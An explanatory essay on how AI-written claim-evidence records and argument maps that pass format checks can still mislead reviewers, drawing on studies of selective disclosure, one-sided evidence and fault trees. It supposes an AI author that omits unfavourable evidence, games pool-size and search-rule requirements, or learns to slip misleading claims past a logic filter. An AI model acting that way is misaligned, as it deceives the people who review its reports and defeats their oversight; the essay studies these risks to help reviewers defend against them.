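# How AI-written argument maps and claim-evidence records can still steer the people who review them

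## What does a valid claim-evidence record or argument map guarantee?

A claim-evidence record is a list or table that links each claim to the evidence its author offers for or against it. An argument map presents the same kind of information in a diagram, where claims are points and the links between them show support or attack. Language models can write both. The reviewer is the person or AI judge who reads the record or map and decides whether to accept its main claim.

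Suppose a manager asks an AI system whether a new software version is ready to release. If the system answers with three pages of fluent prose, the manager has to find the evidence in it. A claim-evidence record would leave out most of the prose, and software could check its form. How much this helps depends on what the check covers.

Machines can check records and maps, as they can check programs and formal proofs. A compiler tests whether a program obeys the grammar of its programming language, and a test suite runs the program and compares the results with the correct ones. A proof checker takes a formal proof, which states every step in a logical language, and accepts it only if each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. This is a far stronger test than a table of evidence usually gets, because it examines the reasoning, while the usual check on a record examines only its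 structure.

### Schemas and format checks

A schema is the set of written rules that fix which fields an output must have and what kind of value each field may hold. A short schema for the manager's question could look like this:

```
claim         text
evidence      a list of one or more entries, each with
                item        text
                source      text
                relation    "supports" or "contradicts"
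confidence    a number from 0 to 1
rationale     text, or null
All fields must appear. No other fields may appear.
```

The following record obeys it:

```
{
  "claim": "This software version is ready to release.",
  "evidence": [
    { "item": "The full test suite passed on Monday.",
      "source": "build log 118",
      "relation": "supports" },
    { "item": "One crash report is still open.",
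      "source": "issue 4021",
      "relation": "contradicts" }
  ],
  "confidence": 0.8,
  "rationale": null
}
```

The format check automatically tests whether an output obeys its schema, and an output that passes is valid. This record would fail if a relation field held "strongly supports", because the schema allows only two values there. It would still pass with a confidence of 0.3, with an invented build log, or with a second favourable item in place of the crash report. The rationale and the item descriptions are free-text fields, which accept any wording.

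A developer can run the check after the model has finished and ask again if the output fails, or use constrained generation to prevent the failure. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the method. A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time, and normally it can pick any token in its vocabulary. OpenAI's software converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that generates the permitted texts and can handle nested structures. After every token, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. For example, if the schema asks for a single field called "value", the model can start with an opening brace but can't write a second one once it has begun the field's name. Training alone brought OpenAI's model of the time to 93% on the company's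 test of complex schemas, and adding the constraint raised that to 100%.

*Structured Outputs*, OpenAI's current guide for developers, promises that the model will not omit a required field or invent a value outside a fixed list. The promise does not cover refusals or answers cut short by a length limit. More importantly, the model can still make mistakes inside the fields, such as a wrong step in an equation, as OpenAI warned in the 2024 announcement.

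*Prober.ai* (2026) describes a tool that asks critical questions of people learning to write arguments. The paper includes a real schema of this kind, with four required fields for questions and four for the passages they refer to. The passage fields can be null, so the model does not have to attach a question to a particular passage. The question fields accept any text. A student will therefore always get something in the field for a question about counterarguments, but the schema has no rule about whether the question is good.

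### The evidence-ledger workflow

A fuller case comes from Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, who designed a workflow for people who draft research with AI. Each entry in their ledger has six parts:

- the claim
- the evidence packet, meaning the passages that accompany the claim
- the support relation between the two
- a review flag, which sends the claim back to its author
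- a confidence value
- a short rationale

The relation takes one of four values. "Supports" is for passages that are enough to prove the claim, and "contradicts" is for passages that go against it. If they leave the claim unproven, the value is "missing evidence". The last value, "mixed evidence", covers passages that disagree with one another, or that bear out only part of the claim and cast doubt on the rest. The relation determines the flag, which is off for "supports" and on for the other three values.

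Chen and colleagues tried the workflow on 2,335 claims from three public fact-checking datasets, whose labels they hid from the AI agent until it had finished. The agent chose the right relation for 1,579 claims (67.6%). The best simpler method on this measure was to call every claim supported, which scored 38.5%. The agent flagged 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that needed an author's attention, and also 295 of the 900 that did not.

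This is useful work for a drafting tool, and it also gives a rough measure of how often well-formed output is wrong. The researchers confirmed before scoring that every batch had the right number of rows in the right order, yet about a third of those rows carried the wrong relation. An author who trusted the flag would have left 770 claims alone as supported, but by the datasets' own labels 165 of these, about one in five, were contradicted, unproven or mixed. The scores cover the relation and the flag but not the confidence value or the rationale, which an author would also read.

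The agent did worst on mixed evidence, where it got 44 of 192 claims right. That category includes the claims that one of the datasets labels as cherry-picking, so the agent was weakest where one-sidedness matters most. "Supports" also describes only the relation between a claim and the evidence in its packet, so whoever chooses that evidence partly determines the answer. The benchmark took its packets from the datasets and did not vary how the evidence was chosen.

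### Why people hope that structure will block persuasion

*Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, quotes the seventeenth-century philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who wanted reasoning to be so explicit that people could settle disputes by calculation. The proposal would require future AI systems with superhuman abilities to argue through a network of small steps. Reviewers would judge each step in isolation, preferably without knowing the topic. If the network argued for a famous conjecture, for example, each reviewer would say only whether one step followed from its stated assumptions, not whether the conjecture was true. An authoritative tone or a good overall story would then have little influence on the reviewers.

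The proposal includes a test called "wiggle-room", in which other AI systems try to build networks that score highly under the same rules but reach contradictory conclusions. If they succeed, a high score is no reason to believe a network's conclusion. The scheme depends on software being able to predict how human reviewers would answer, which the proposal acknowledges is a non-trivial assumption.

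Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, apply a similar idea to AI judges that exist today. When a language model reads a whole debate and ranks the arguments, its ranking may reflect tone, length or narrative as well as the merits. They instead asked each of six models a narrow question about every ordered pair of arguments, namely how strongly the first attacks the second, and left the ranking to a fixed formula. With their default settings the formula is

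strength = (1 + 0.6 × defence) / (1 + attack)

where "attack" adds up the strengths of an argument's attackers, each weighted by how hard it attacks, and "defence" does the same for arguments that attack those attackers. The computation repeats until the numbers settle. On 300 machine-written debates the average agreement between two models' rankings, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, rose from between 0.31 and 0.34 to about 0.62.

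Agreement of this sort shows that the method is reproducible, not that it is right. Misra and colleagues' score measures how well an argument withstands the attacks that appear in the graph. They are careful not to present it as a measure of truth, and it does not correlate with human ratings of how convincing an argument is. An argument without attackers counts as sufficient by default and has a strength of 1 under the formula. One unanswered attacker of full weight lowers the strength to 0.5, but if that attacker is left off the map, the strength stays at 1.

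The most ambitious version, proposed in *Provably safe systems* (2023), would require even inscrutable AI systems to supply machine-checkable safety proofs for the actions they recommend. This is attractive because the check works the same way whoever wrote the proof, so an AI system with bad aims gains nothing by writing persuasively.

Other designers want structure to help people think. In *Guided Sensemaking*, Bhatia, Parent and colleagues (2026) present a platform on which participants write their own views and AI agents turn the text into a map of claims, evidence, support and attack. They argue that chat produces a linear, fragmented stream in which the reasoning is hard to follow. In their worked example, a student writes that collaborative documents can be very confusing, especially large spreadsheets, and the agent adds the claim "Collaborative editing is confusing" to the map. The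 new entry is well formed, but it omits the student's qualifications.

### Form, truth, inference and fairness

Much of the confidence in structured output comes from running together four properties that a record can have separately.

| Property | What it requires | In the release record |
|---|---|---|
| Valid form | The output obeys its schema. | Each relation field holds one of the two permitted words. |
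| True entries | Each entry is correct. | The test suite did pass on Monday. |
| Sound inference | The conclusion follows from entries that are true. | The listed items justify a confidence of 0.8. |
| Fair picture | The entries together leave the reviewer about where all the relevant evidence would. | The list reflects the known faults as well as the passed tests. |

Calling a record valid means only that it has passed its format check. This is easy to confuse with validity in logic, where an inference is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not those premises are true, and sound if the premises are also true.

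A format check establishes the first property and none of the others. Formal methods can go further. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 works in *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* and found good results where the claims are arithmetical. One system that compares financial claims with companies' filed data accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while rival methods accepted between 6 and 92. The weak point is the translation from sentences into logic. A logic solver's guarantee covers only the formula it received, so if a language model has silently mistranslated the original sentence, the result is what they call a "confidently wrong certificate". They consider this worse than no certificate, because it survives scrutiny that a bare verdict would not.

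*Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that even a faultless proof from plausible axioms to a controversial conclusion only obliges people to accept the conclusion or give up an axiom, and doesn't help them decide which. Its author had the language model Claude write three such proofs and judged that one of them depended entirely on a single definition. A proof checker would not flag this. Whoever writes a proof chooses its definitions and axioms, and a reader who sees only that the proof passed may not notice how much those choices decided.

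### How a sound claim can mislead

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that a claim can follow logically from verified premises and still mislead readers. In their example, a fact-checking system holds one verified premise, that tariffs for France will go up 10%. Someone submits the claim that tariffs will go up 10% for either France or some other European countries. The system passes the claim because, in standard logic, "A or B" is true whenever A is true. But people who read the claim tend to infer that other countries may face the increase, which the premise does not support.

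The same premise also implies "if interest rates do not fall, tariffs for France will rise", because in logic a conditional is true whenever its second half is true. Readers take the statement to mean that a fall in interest rates would prevent the rise. Logic also permits the step from "tariffs will rise" to "it is possible that tariffs will rise", but readers of the weaker sentence infer that the rise is uncertain. In a release record, this last step would be easy to make and hard to catch. If the team has confirmed that a fault locks users out, the entry "this fault may lock users out" follows from what the team knows, but it makes the fault seem less serious.

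This is a position paper. Chan and colleagues ran no experiment on readers and base their account of what people infer on earlier research in cognitive science and linguistics. One objection they answer is that users could inspect the logical derivation themselves. They reply that many will not, and that the derivation would not reliably reveal what a reader will infer. Another objection is that manipulators prefer plain assertions to logical compounds. Their reply, a reasonable prediction, is that a model trained to get past a logic filter could learn to write compounds.

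Their remedy is to have a language model list the further conclusions that people would probably draw from a claim, check each against the premises, and lower the claim's score for each one that fails. This requires extra checking for every claim, and the model may produce irrelevant or biased inferences. Kekatos and colleagues accept the objection as a real limit on formal methods. Soundness depends on what sentences mean and whether they are true, so a sound argument can still mislead people through what they infer from it.

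A table of twenty true sentences offers more chances to mislead in this way than a single sentence does. The author also chooses which items to include, how to divide, arrange and name them, what number to put in the confidence field, and what to write in the comments.

### When a valid record can still steer

More generally, an AI can influence a reviewer through any change to its output that affects the reviewer's judgement but not the result of the format check.

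The evidence pool is all the relevant items that a record's author could have included. Suppose two records, r₁ and r₂, are drawn from the same pool and both pass the format check. Let J(r) be the probability that the reviewer gives to the main claim after reading record r. The residual influence between the two records is J(r₁) − J(r₂). If the manager would be 80% sure that the software is ready after reading one valid record but 55% sure after reading the other, the residual influence is 25 percentage points, and the format check has not reduced it.

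Presentation can sway AI judges that read ordinary prose. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) edited only the presentation of scientific papers, leaving their scientific content fixed, and the edits raised AI reviewers' scores across several mainstream models and review templates. Reframing a paper to change how the reviewer understood it worked far better than polishing its surface, and attempts to explain away particular criticisms often backfired. A paper gives its author far more freedom than a record with fixed fields, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a record still leaves room for reframing in its claim titles and choice of entries.

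A difference between two records does not prove intent to manipulate, because an honest author must also choose what to list and what to call it. Zero residual influence would not prove a format good either, since a format that led every reviewer to the same wrong answer would score zero. *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions* makes a parallel point, that having little wiggle-room is necessary for rules to force correct answers but not sufficient. So it helps to have a case where the right answer is known.

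### Odds, likelihood ratios and a pool of twelve items

Suppose the evidence pool for the earlier claim, "this software version is ready to release", holds twelve items. Six favour the claim and six count against it, all with equal force.

Odds express a probability by comparing the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. To convert odds back to a probability, divide the first number by the sum of the two, so odds of 4 to 1 become 4/(4 + 1) = 80%.

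The likelihood ratio of an item of evidence is how many times more probable the item is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 80% of ready versions pass a stress test, and 40% of unready versions also pass it. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2. If a certain kind of crash report turns up for 30% of ready versions and 60% of unready ones, such a report has a ratio of 0.3/0.6 = 1/2. An item with a ratio of 1 has no bearing on the claim.

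Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a simple form in these terms:

odds after the evidence = odds before × the likelihood ratio of each item in turn

The multiplication is correct only if the items are independent, in the sense that once you know whether the version is ready, learning one item tells you nothing more about the others. Suppose that this holds for all twelve. Six of them have a likelihood ratio of 2 and six have a ratio of 1/2. If the manager starts at even odds, one favourable item moves the odds to 2 to 1, or about 67%, and one unfavourable item brings them back to 1 to 1. For the whole pool the calculation is

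1 × 2⁶ × (1/2)⁶ = 64/64 = 1

which is odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. Someone who has seen everything should be exactly as unsure as before.

The schema for the release record requires at least one item but doesn't restrict which items are chosen. It therefore accepts 4,095 different selections from the twelve. Only 923 of them contain equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable items and so give the same 50% as the full pool.

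## Can a list of true, sourced items mislead by what it leaves out?

The author of the release record has twelve items to choose from, six on each side. Suppose it lists four of the favourable items and one of the unfavourable ones. Every entry is true and has a source, the list even admits a fault, and the record passes the format check. A manager who starts at even odds and takes the five items at face value gets

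1 × 2⁴ × 1/2 = 8

which is odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. The full pool supports only 50%, so leaving out seven items has moved the manager by 39 percentage points.

### The same five items under different selection rules

A careful manager would want to know how the author picked the five items. Suppose the manager knows that the pool holds twelve items and that this author shows four favourable items and one unfavourable item whenever the pool contains them. The manager can then conclude from the record only that between four and eleven of the twelve items are favourable.

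How strongly does that support the claim? The likelihood ratios of 2 and 1/2 fix the underlying probabilities: each item comes out favourable with probability 2/3 if the version is ready and 1/3 if it is not. The number of favourable items in the pool then follows the binomial distribution, the standard formula for counting successes in a series of independent trials. For a ready version,

P(k favourable items) = C(12, k) × (2/3)ᵏ × (1/3)¹²⁻ᵏ

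where C(12, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of twelve. For an unready version, 2/3 and 1/3 change places. The quickest route is to subtract the pools that would have prevented this record, namely those with 0, 1, 2, 3 or 12 favourable items:

ready: 1 − (1 + 24 + 264 + 1,760 + 4,096) / 531,441 = 0.988

not ready: 1 − (4,096 + 24,576 + 67,584 + 112,640 + 1) / 531,441 = 0.607

odds: 0.988 / 0.607 = 1.63 to 1, or about 62%

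This is still 12 points above what the full pool supports, because the manager cannot tell a pool with six favourable items from one with nine. But the manager has made no mistake, since someone who reasoned this way over many releases would be right on average.

If the author had instead drawn five items at random and happened to get four favourable ones, 89% would be the correct answer, because a random draw gives no reason to expect the omitted items to be less favourable. The same five entries can therefore justify 89% or 62%, depending on how the author selected them, and the schema has no field for recording that.

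Bull and Watson (2017), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, draw a similar distinction for court cases. A document has a "face-value signal", which depends on how likely the document is to exist in different states of the world. The litigant's choice to disclose it provides separate information. In a later version, Bull and Watson (2018) show that genuine evidence may mislead when the litigant's private information is strong enough relative to the face-value signal. An AI system that has read the whole issue tracker is in a position like the litigant's when it reports to a manager who has not read it.

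### Unravelling

Suppose the manager goes further and treats every item that the author left out as unfavourable. The manager then counts four favourable items and eight unfavourable ones from the five-item record, which gives odds of 2⁴ × (1/2)⁸ = 1/16, or a probability of about 6%. The author therefore does worse by leaving out any favourable item. If the author adds the two remaining favourable items, the manager counts six on each side and arrives at 50%, the right answer.

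The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published general versions of this argument in 1981. In a simple example, sellers have goods with a quality from 1 to 5, which they can prove or keep quiet about. Sellers with a 5 prove it, because buyers would otherwise take their goods for average. Buyers then know that a silent seller has a 4 at best and lower their guess, so sellers with a 4 gain by speaking up. The same reasoning applies to the 3s and then the 2s, until only the 1s gain nothing by speaking and buyers take silence to mean the worst. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for claim-evidence records, nobody would need to force authors to be complete.

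It needs several things to be true:

- The author can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.
- Disclosure costs little.
- The author has the evidence, and the reader knows that it does.
- The reader knows which conclusion the author wants.
- The reader draws the right inference from silence, and the author expects this.

A release record can easily fail the third condition. If it contains no entry about load testing, the test may have gone badly, nobody may have run one, or the model may never have looked for the results. A manager can't assume the worst about every missing item, because they would then never release anything.

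Unravelling is often incomplete in markets too. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) point out in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* that most restaurants do not post their hygiene grades unless they have to, and that universities often publicise only the rankings in which they do well. Such cases have many possible causes, including the cost of disclosure and sellers who avoid collecting awkward data. To find out whether readers' inferences were part of the problem, the three economists built a game that excluded the other causes.

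### Readers who were not sceptical enough

The game's 324 participants each played 45 rounds. In every round, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5 and showed it to a sender, who could report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, senders earned more when the receiver guessed high, and both knew this. According to the theory, senders should report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers should guess 1 when the sender says nothing.

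When participants kept the same role and got no feedback, senders reported 97% of the 5s and 82% of the 3s but only 42% of the 2s. When a sender reported nothing, receivers guessed 2.24 on average, while the unreported numbers averaged 1.73. Receivers who ignored the silence would have guessed 3, so they did correct for it, but too little, and a sender with a 2 did better on average by hiding it.

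Jin and colleagues also asked the receivers what they believed about the senders. Receivers knew that senders almost never reported a 1, but they underestimated how often senders reported a 2 or a 3, so they overestimated the chance that a hidden number was a 2 or a 3. Receivers still guessed too high in a group whose members switched roles at random, where the average guess for a hidden number was 2.28 and the true average was 1.80. When the economists multiplied the payoffs by ten for one extra decision, receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings as before.

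Immediate feedback helped. In another group, players learned after every round what the number had been and whether the sender had reported it. In the last fifteen rounds, these receivers guessed 1.50 on average when the sender reported nothing, and the true average was 1.46. Summary statistics did not help. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed players in both role-switching groups how often senders had reported each number, but guesses did not fall in the next five rounds.

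A manager could learn in the same way only if someone went through the evidence pool after each release decision and pointed out what the record had left out. Few organisations do this. A bad release may eventually show that something was missing, but usually months later, when the failure could have several other explanations.

Records also differ from this game by disclosing many things at once. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which senders had one or two attributes to disclose. When they had two, they disclosed more unfavourable information, because they expected receivers to become more sceptical about whatever remained hidden, especially if they revealed only one attribute. The receivers did not become more sceptical. This suggests that an author can list one fault and leave out another without arousing the suspicion that a rational reader would feel.

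*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that is closer still to the release record. Senders chose verifiable evidence from a larger pool to influence a receiver, and the design separated the effect of selecting evidence from that of concealing it. Participants' behaviour confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions, so people do select evidence this way when they have the chance.

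### Knowing that half the case is missing

In the disclosure game, a receiver has to work out what the sender's silence means. A reader who has seen only one side of a legal dispute has an easier task, because the other side obviously has arguments too. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people allow for the arguments they haven't seen.

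Researchers gave 137 students short accounts of six legal cases. In one, a union representative was arrested for trespassing after he insisted on talking to employees on the floor of a shop. His side argued that the shop had allowed such visits for three years and wanted to intimidate him. The shop's side argued that the union contract let it confine meetings to a back room during breaks. Some students read the background and one side's arguments, and others read only the background. A third group, called jurors, read both sides and voted. Everyone then predicted how many of twenty jurors had voted for the plaintiff and gave a range they felt 90% sure contained the true number.

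The researchers tried to make the task easy. They repeatedly told the one-sided readers that the jurors had seen both sides, and the arguments added no facts to the background and were fairly predictable from it. Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments still predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, compared with 11.3 for the jurors and 9.5 for those who had read only the defendant's arguments.

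The one-sided readers were also more confident, giving ranges that averaged 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for the jurors. Yet readers of the plaintiff's side were less accurate than the jurors, and readers of the defendant's side were no more accurate. Brenner and colleagues attribute the extra confidence to coherence, meaning that people feel surer when everything in front of them points the same way, and a second side introduces conflict. The difference in width is small, but people missing half the arguments should be less sure and give wider ranges.

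The lean towards the visible side was largest when the jury split evenly and both sides had strong arguments. This is unfortunate for anyone who uses records to help with hard decisions, because a reviewer most needs to see the other side in close cases.

A second experiment, with 54 students, checked that voting before predicting had not distorted the jurors' answers. In a third, 203 students watched actors deliver closing arguments of nearly four minutes for two of the cases. The gap grew, with viewers of the plaintiff's lawyer predicting 12.6 votes, viewers of the defendant's lawyer 7.7, and viewers of both 9.9. Viewers of one side again gave narrower ranges, 7.9 votes compared with 8.6 for viewers of both.

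The fourth experiment tested a remedy with 149 students, who each read one side of each of two cases. Half of them first rated, on a five-point scale, how much weaker or stronger they expected the other side's arguments to be than the ones they had read. The average gap between readers of the plaintiff's side and readers of the defendant's side was 7.1 votes out of 20 without this question and 2.7 with it.

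It seems the students had not thought about the unseen side until somebody asked. They had not dismissed it as weak, since they rated it only slightly weaker than the side they had read.

This finding may not fully carry over to a release record, because the participants were students predicting votes, and they read short arguments rather than lists of evidence. The remedy may also work less well on records. The students had the full background and could guess the missing arguments from it, but a manager who rates the strength of "the other side" has no way to guess that issue 4,021 reports a crash.

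### Out of sight even when the rule is known

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) told participants exactly how the computer selected the evidence they saw. The computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers that agreed with the guess. If there were fewer than three, it added others at random to make three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could begin.

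In one task the first number was 150. A participant who guessed "above 100" next saw 110, 150 and 110. Two numbers were missing, and since the computer would have shown anything above 100, both had to be low. A missing low number is 70 on average, so the best estimate is

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

while the average of the visible numbers is 130. A control group of 38 people saw the same four numbers and also two 70s in place of the missing ones, and gave a median answer of 110. The 74 people who had to infer the 70s for themselves gave a median of 120.

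Enke measured the error with a neglect score, χ, defined by

estimate = (1 − χ) × correct estimate + χ × average of the visible numbers

plus random noise. A score of 0 means full correction and a score of 1 means that the person ignored the hidden numbers entirely. Across eight tasks the average was 0.49. An average near one half might suggest that everyone corrects halfway, but few people did. About 60% of participants were best described as either fully correct or fully neglectful. Among those who behaved consistently, 87% fell exactly into one of these two types. For an organisation this means that the average effect of a selective record could hide a large difference between managers, some of whom discount it properly while others take it at face value.

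Several further treatments suggest that the neglectful participants didn't think of the hidden numbers, rather than being unable to correct for them. In one, the computer chose at random which numbers to hide, so participants didn't need to correct for selection and only had to remember that an unseen number averages 100. They neglected the hidden numbers just as much. In another, Enke made the visible numbers harder to add up, while every hidden number was 70. Neglect rose, presumably because the arithmetic took attention away from what was missing. A longer or more detailed record could likewise distract reviewers from what it leaves out.

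A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the average score from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. The rating question in the legal cases had a similar effect, and the hint is about as easy to add. The hint did not remove the error, so some people probably find the correction itself difficult.

Feedback eventually helped players in the disclosure game, but it made no difference in Enke's experiment. A separate group did six practice tasks and learned the true average after each pair, then neglected hidden numbers as much as the other participants did. The two results are compatible, because players in the disclosure game had 45 rounds and were told which number the sender had kept back. Enke's participants learned that their estimate was off but had to work out why.

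### Omission without intent

In the examples so far, items were left out because the author chose what suited its purpose or a computer followed a slanted rule. An AI system can leave out items in the same way without trying to persuade anyone, because models tend to generate some points and miss others.

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 human-written essays from 195 *New York Times* debates with essays on the same questions by five leading language models. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene and dropping the anxious pursuit of sterility. The nine human writers made that argument twice between them, but also wrote about hand-washing, advertising, religious purification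 and cultural differences in hygiene standards.

Asking for variety helped only partly. When Kim and colleagues instructed the models to vary their claims as widely as possible, a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct human arguments, and all five models together produced 73.9%. Together they found nearly every argument that several humans had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single person had made. A manager who asks a second model to check the first one's list should expect it to miss some of the same things, especially narrow and specific ones. A fault that could stop a release may well be among them.

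The study measured variety, not quality, and an unusual argument can be a bad one. It also used essays rather than structured records. In pilot runs, however, several models dropped or shortened essays when asked for more than three at once in a structured format, so the researchers switched to plain text with markers between the essays. A schema meant to make output complete may sometimes cause a model to leave material out.

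Omissions do more harm when they affect one side more than the other, as they seem to in AI-written reviews of scientific papers, which often have separate fields for strengths and weaknesses. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025) extracted the concepts mentioned in reviews of 1,683 papers. For good papers at one 2025 conference, OpenAI's GPT-4o mentioned 15.74% more concepts than human reviewers did in the strengths section, but 59.42% fewer in the weaknesses section. Human reviews had 50% more content for weak papers than for good ones, while GPT-4o's had only 5.7% more. A model that writes about the same amount whatever the quality of the paper may fill every field and still give little sign that a paper is weak.

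Later studies, which include newer models than GPT-4o, also find that AI reviews are uneven. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) collected 11,000 reviews from five models, including GPT-5, with fixed fields for strengths, weaknesses and questions. Most of the reviews were longer than human ones, and GPT-5's were almost three times as long, yet the models frequently missed weaknesses that human reviewers had noted. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which includes GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, human reviewers criticised papers for lack of novelty more than the models did, and Gemini's criticisms focused on method. Someone who read only Gemini's reviews could learn a lot about a paper's methods without realising that the work had been done before.

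*Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) reports the widest gap. It compared AI reviews of 98 health research outputs with specialists' reports. On a scale where 1 means full coverage, the AI reviews scored 0.76 to 0.79 for the specialists' favourable points and 0.20 to 0.24 for their unfavourable ones. The two ranges come from different groups of papers, those the models had rated too low and those they had rated too high, so the comparison is not clean. The main results come from a small model with 8 billion parameters, and another model judged which points were covered. I trust the direction of the difference more than its size.

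All these studies use the human reviewers' points as the standard. Some of those points are surely wrong, and a model is right to leave out an unfounded criticism. But errors would have to be much more common among the criticisms than among the compliments to explain the whole pattern.

Summaries also leave things out. Elaraby and Litman (2026), in *ARC*, scored how much of the key reasoning in long legal opinions survived in summaries by eight openly available models. Reference summaries scored 0.98, and the best model scored about 0.73. The models were small. They had not been asked to favour one party, but a person relying on their summaries would still have missed part of the court's reasoning.

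### Three remedies and how to satisfy them on paper

The simplest remedy is to declare the size of the pool. A field such as "relevant items found: 12" tells the manager that seven are missing and makes the correction from 89% to 62% possible. The number matters a great deal. With an author who shows four favourable items and one unfavourable one whenever it can, the record justifies these probabilities:

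| Items in the pool | Probability that the version is ready |
|---|---|
| 5 | 89% |
| 8 | 77% |
| 12 | 62% |
| 24 | 50.5% |

Almost any version, ready or not, will have at least four good items and one bad one in a pool of twenty-four, so a record that lists only those five is almost useless for judging whether the version is ready.

An author can technically meet the requirement by deciding that only five items are relevant. The format check can confirm that the field holds a whole number, but not that the number is right. Even an honest count takes work, because somebody has to search the whole pool. The number alone may not change much, since Enke's participants knew both the size of the pool and the selection rule. It would be sensible to also ask the reviewer, next to the number, to estimate what the missing items contain. Better still, the author could declare how many items fall on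 each side, which in this case would lead the manager straight to 50% if the author has sorted them fairly.

A fixed search rule limits the author's control over which items are selected. It specifies in advance where the author must look and which results the record must include, for example every high-severity issue opened in the last thirty days. If the rule doesn't depend on which side an item supports, the author has much less room to slant the record. Suppose it requires five items drawn at random from the pool of twelve. Only 96 of the 792 possible draws contain four or more favourable items, so a record at least as flattering as the one above would turn up about 12% of the time. However, a rule written in advance will sometimes include trivial issues and exclude an important one.

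An author can appear to follow such a rule by trying several and reporting the one with the best results. With ten independent random draws, the chance that at least one contains four or more favourable items rises to 73%. A model might also choose a thirty-day window that starts just after a bad week, or search a tracker that doesn't receive customers' complaints. For the remedy to work, someone other than the author must set the rule before the search, and a log must preserve every search the author ran.

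Finally, the schema can require at least one item of contrary evidence. This prevents the most lopsided records, but the improvement can be small. Without the requirement, the author could list all six favourable items and reach odds of 64 to 1, or 98.5%. With it, the author adds one unfavourable item and reaches 32 to 1, or 97%. The five-item record at the start of this section already meets the requirement. In a real pool the items would also differ in strength, and an author could choose the weakest objection, such as a misaligned button. The peer reviews suggest that a model may do something similar by accident.

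The requirement can also cause errors when the author is honest. If a search turns up no contrary evidence, a model that must fill the field may invent some. The designer can allow the answer "none found", but then a lazy or slanted author can give that answer too. A stricter schema might demand equal numbers of items for and against. That would produce the correct 50% here, but it would also produce 50% for a pool with ten favourable items and two unfavourable ones, where the full evidence gives odds of 256 to 1.

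## How do missing or divided branches change what a reader concludes?

Readers can't tell from a list whether its author left anything out. In a diagram, the author can add a branch called "all other problems" to cover whatever the other branches omit. This protects readers only if they give that branch enough weight. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people do, using a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start.

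### The car that would not start

A fault tree begins with a failure and branches into the things that could cause it. Engineers use such trees to judge how likely a complex system is to fail. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reproduces a fault tree of how radioactive waste might escape from a salt mine. A meteorite or a volcano could release it directly, or groundwater could carry it out after an accident such as careless drilling. An argument map has much the same form, with a claim in place of the failure and reasons in place of the causes. In both cases, the author decides which branches to draw.

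The full car tree had six named branches, each listing specific causes, and a seventh for all other problems. The researchers asked college students to think of 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because a car would not start, and to divide them among the branches. Some students saw a pruned tree with three of the named branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

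| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29 students) | Second pruned tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | missing |
| Starting system | 19.5% | missing | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | missing |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | missing | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | missing |
| Mischief | 5.1% | missing | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
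| Correct share for "all other problems" | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The last row adds together the shares that students gave, in the full tree, to the missing branches and to "all other problems" (7.8%). Pruning a diagram doesn't change why cars break down, so "all other problems" should have absorbed the missing branches' shares. In the first pruned tree it should have gained 39 percentage points but gained only 6. The other 33 points went to the battery, the fuel system and the engine, and each of their shares grew by more than half. In the second pruned tree, "all other problems" gained 15 of the 53 points it should have gained.

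A follow-up study found the same pattern. People who saw a pruned tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start at all, a result that matters more for a release decision. Removing large sections of the tree had little effect on how complete people thought it was.

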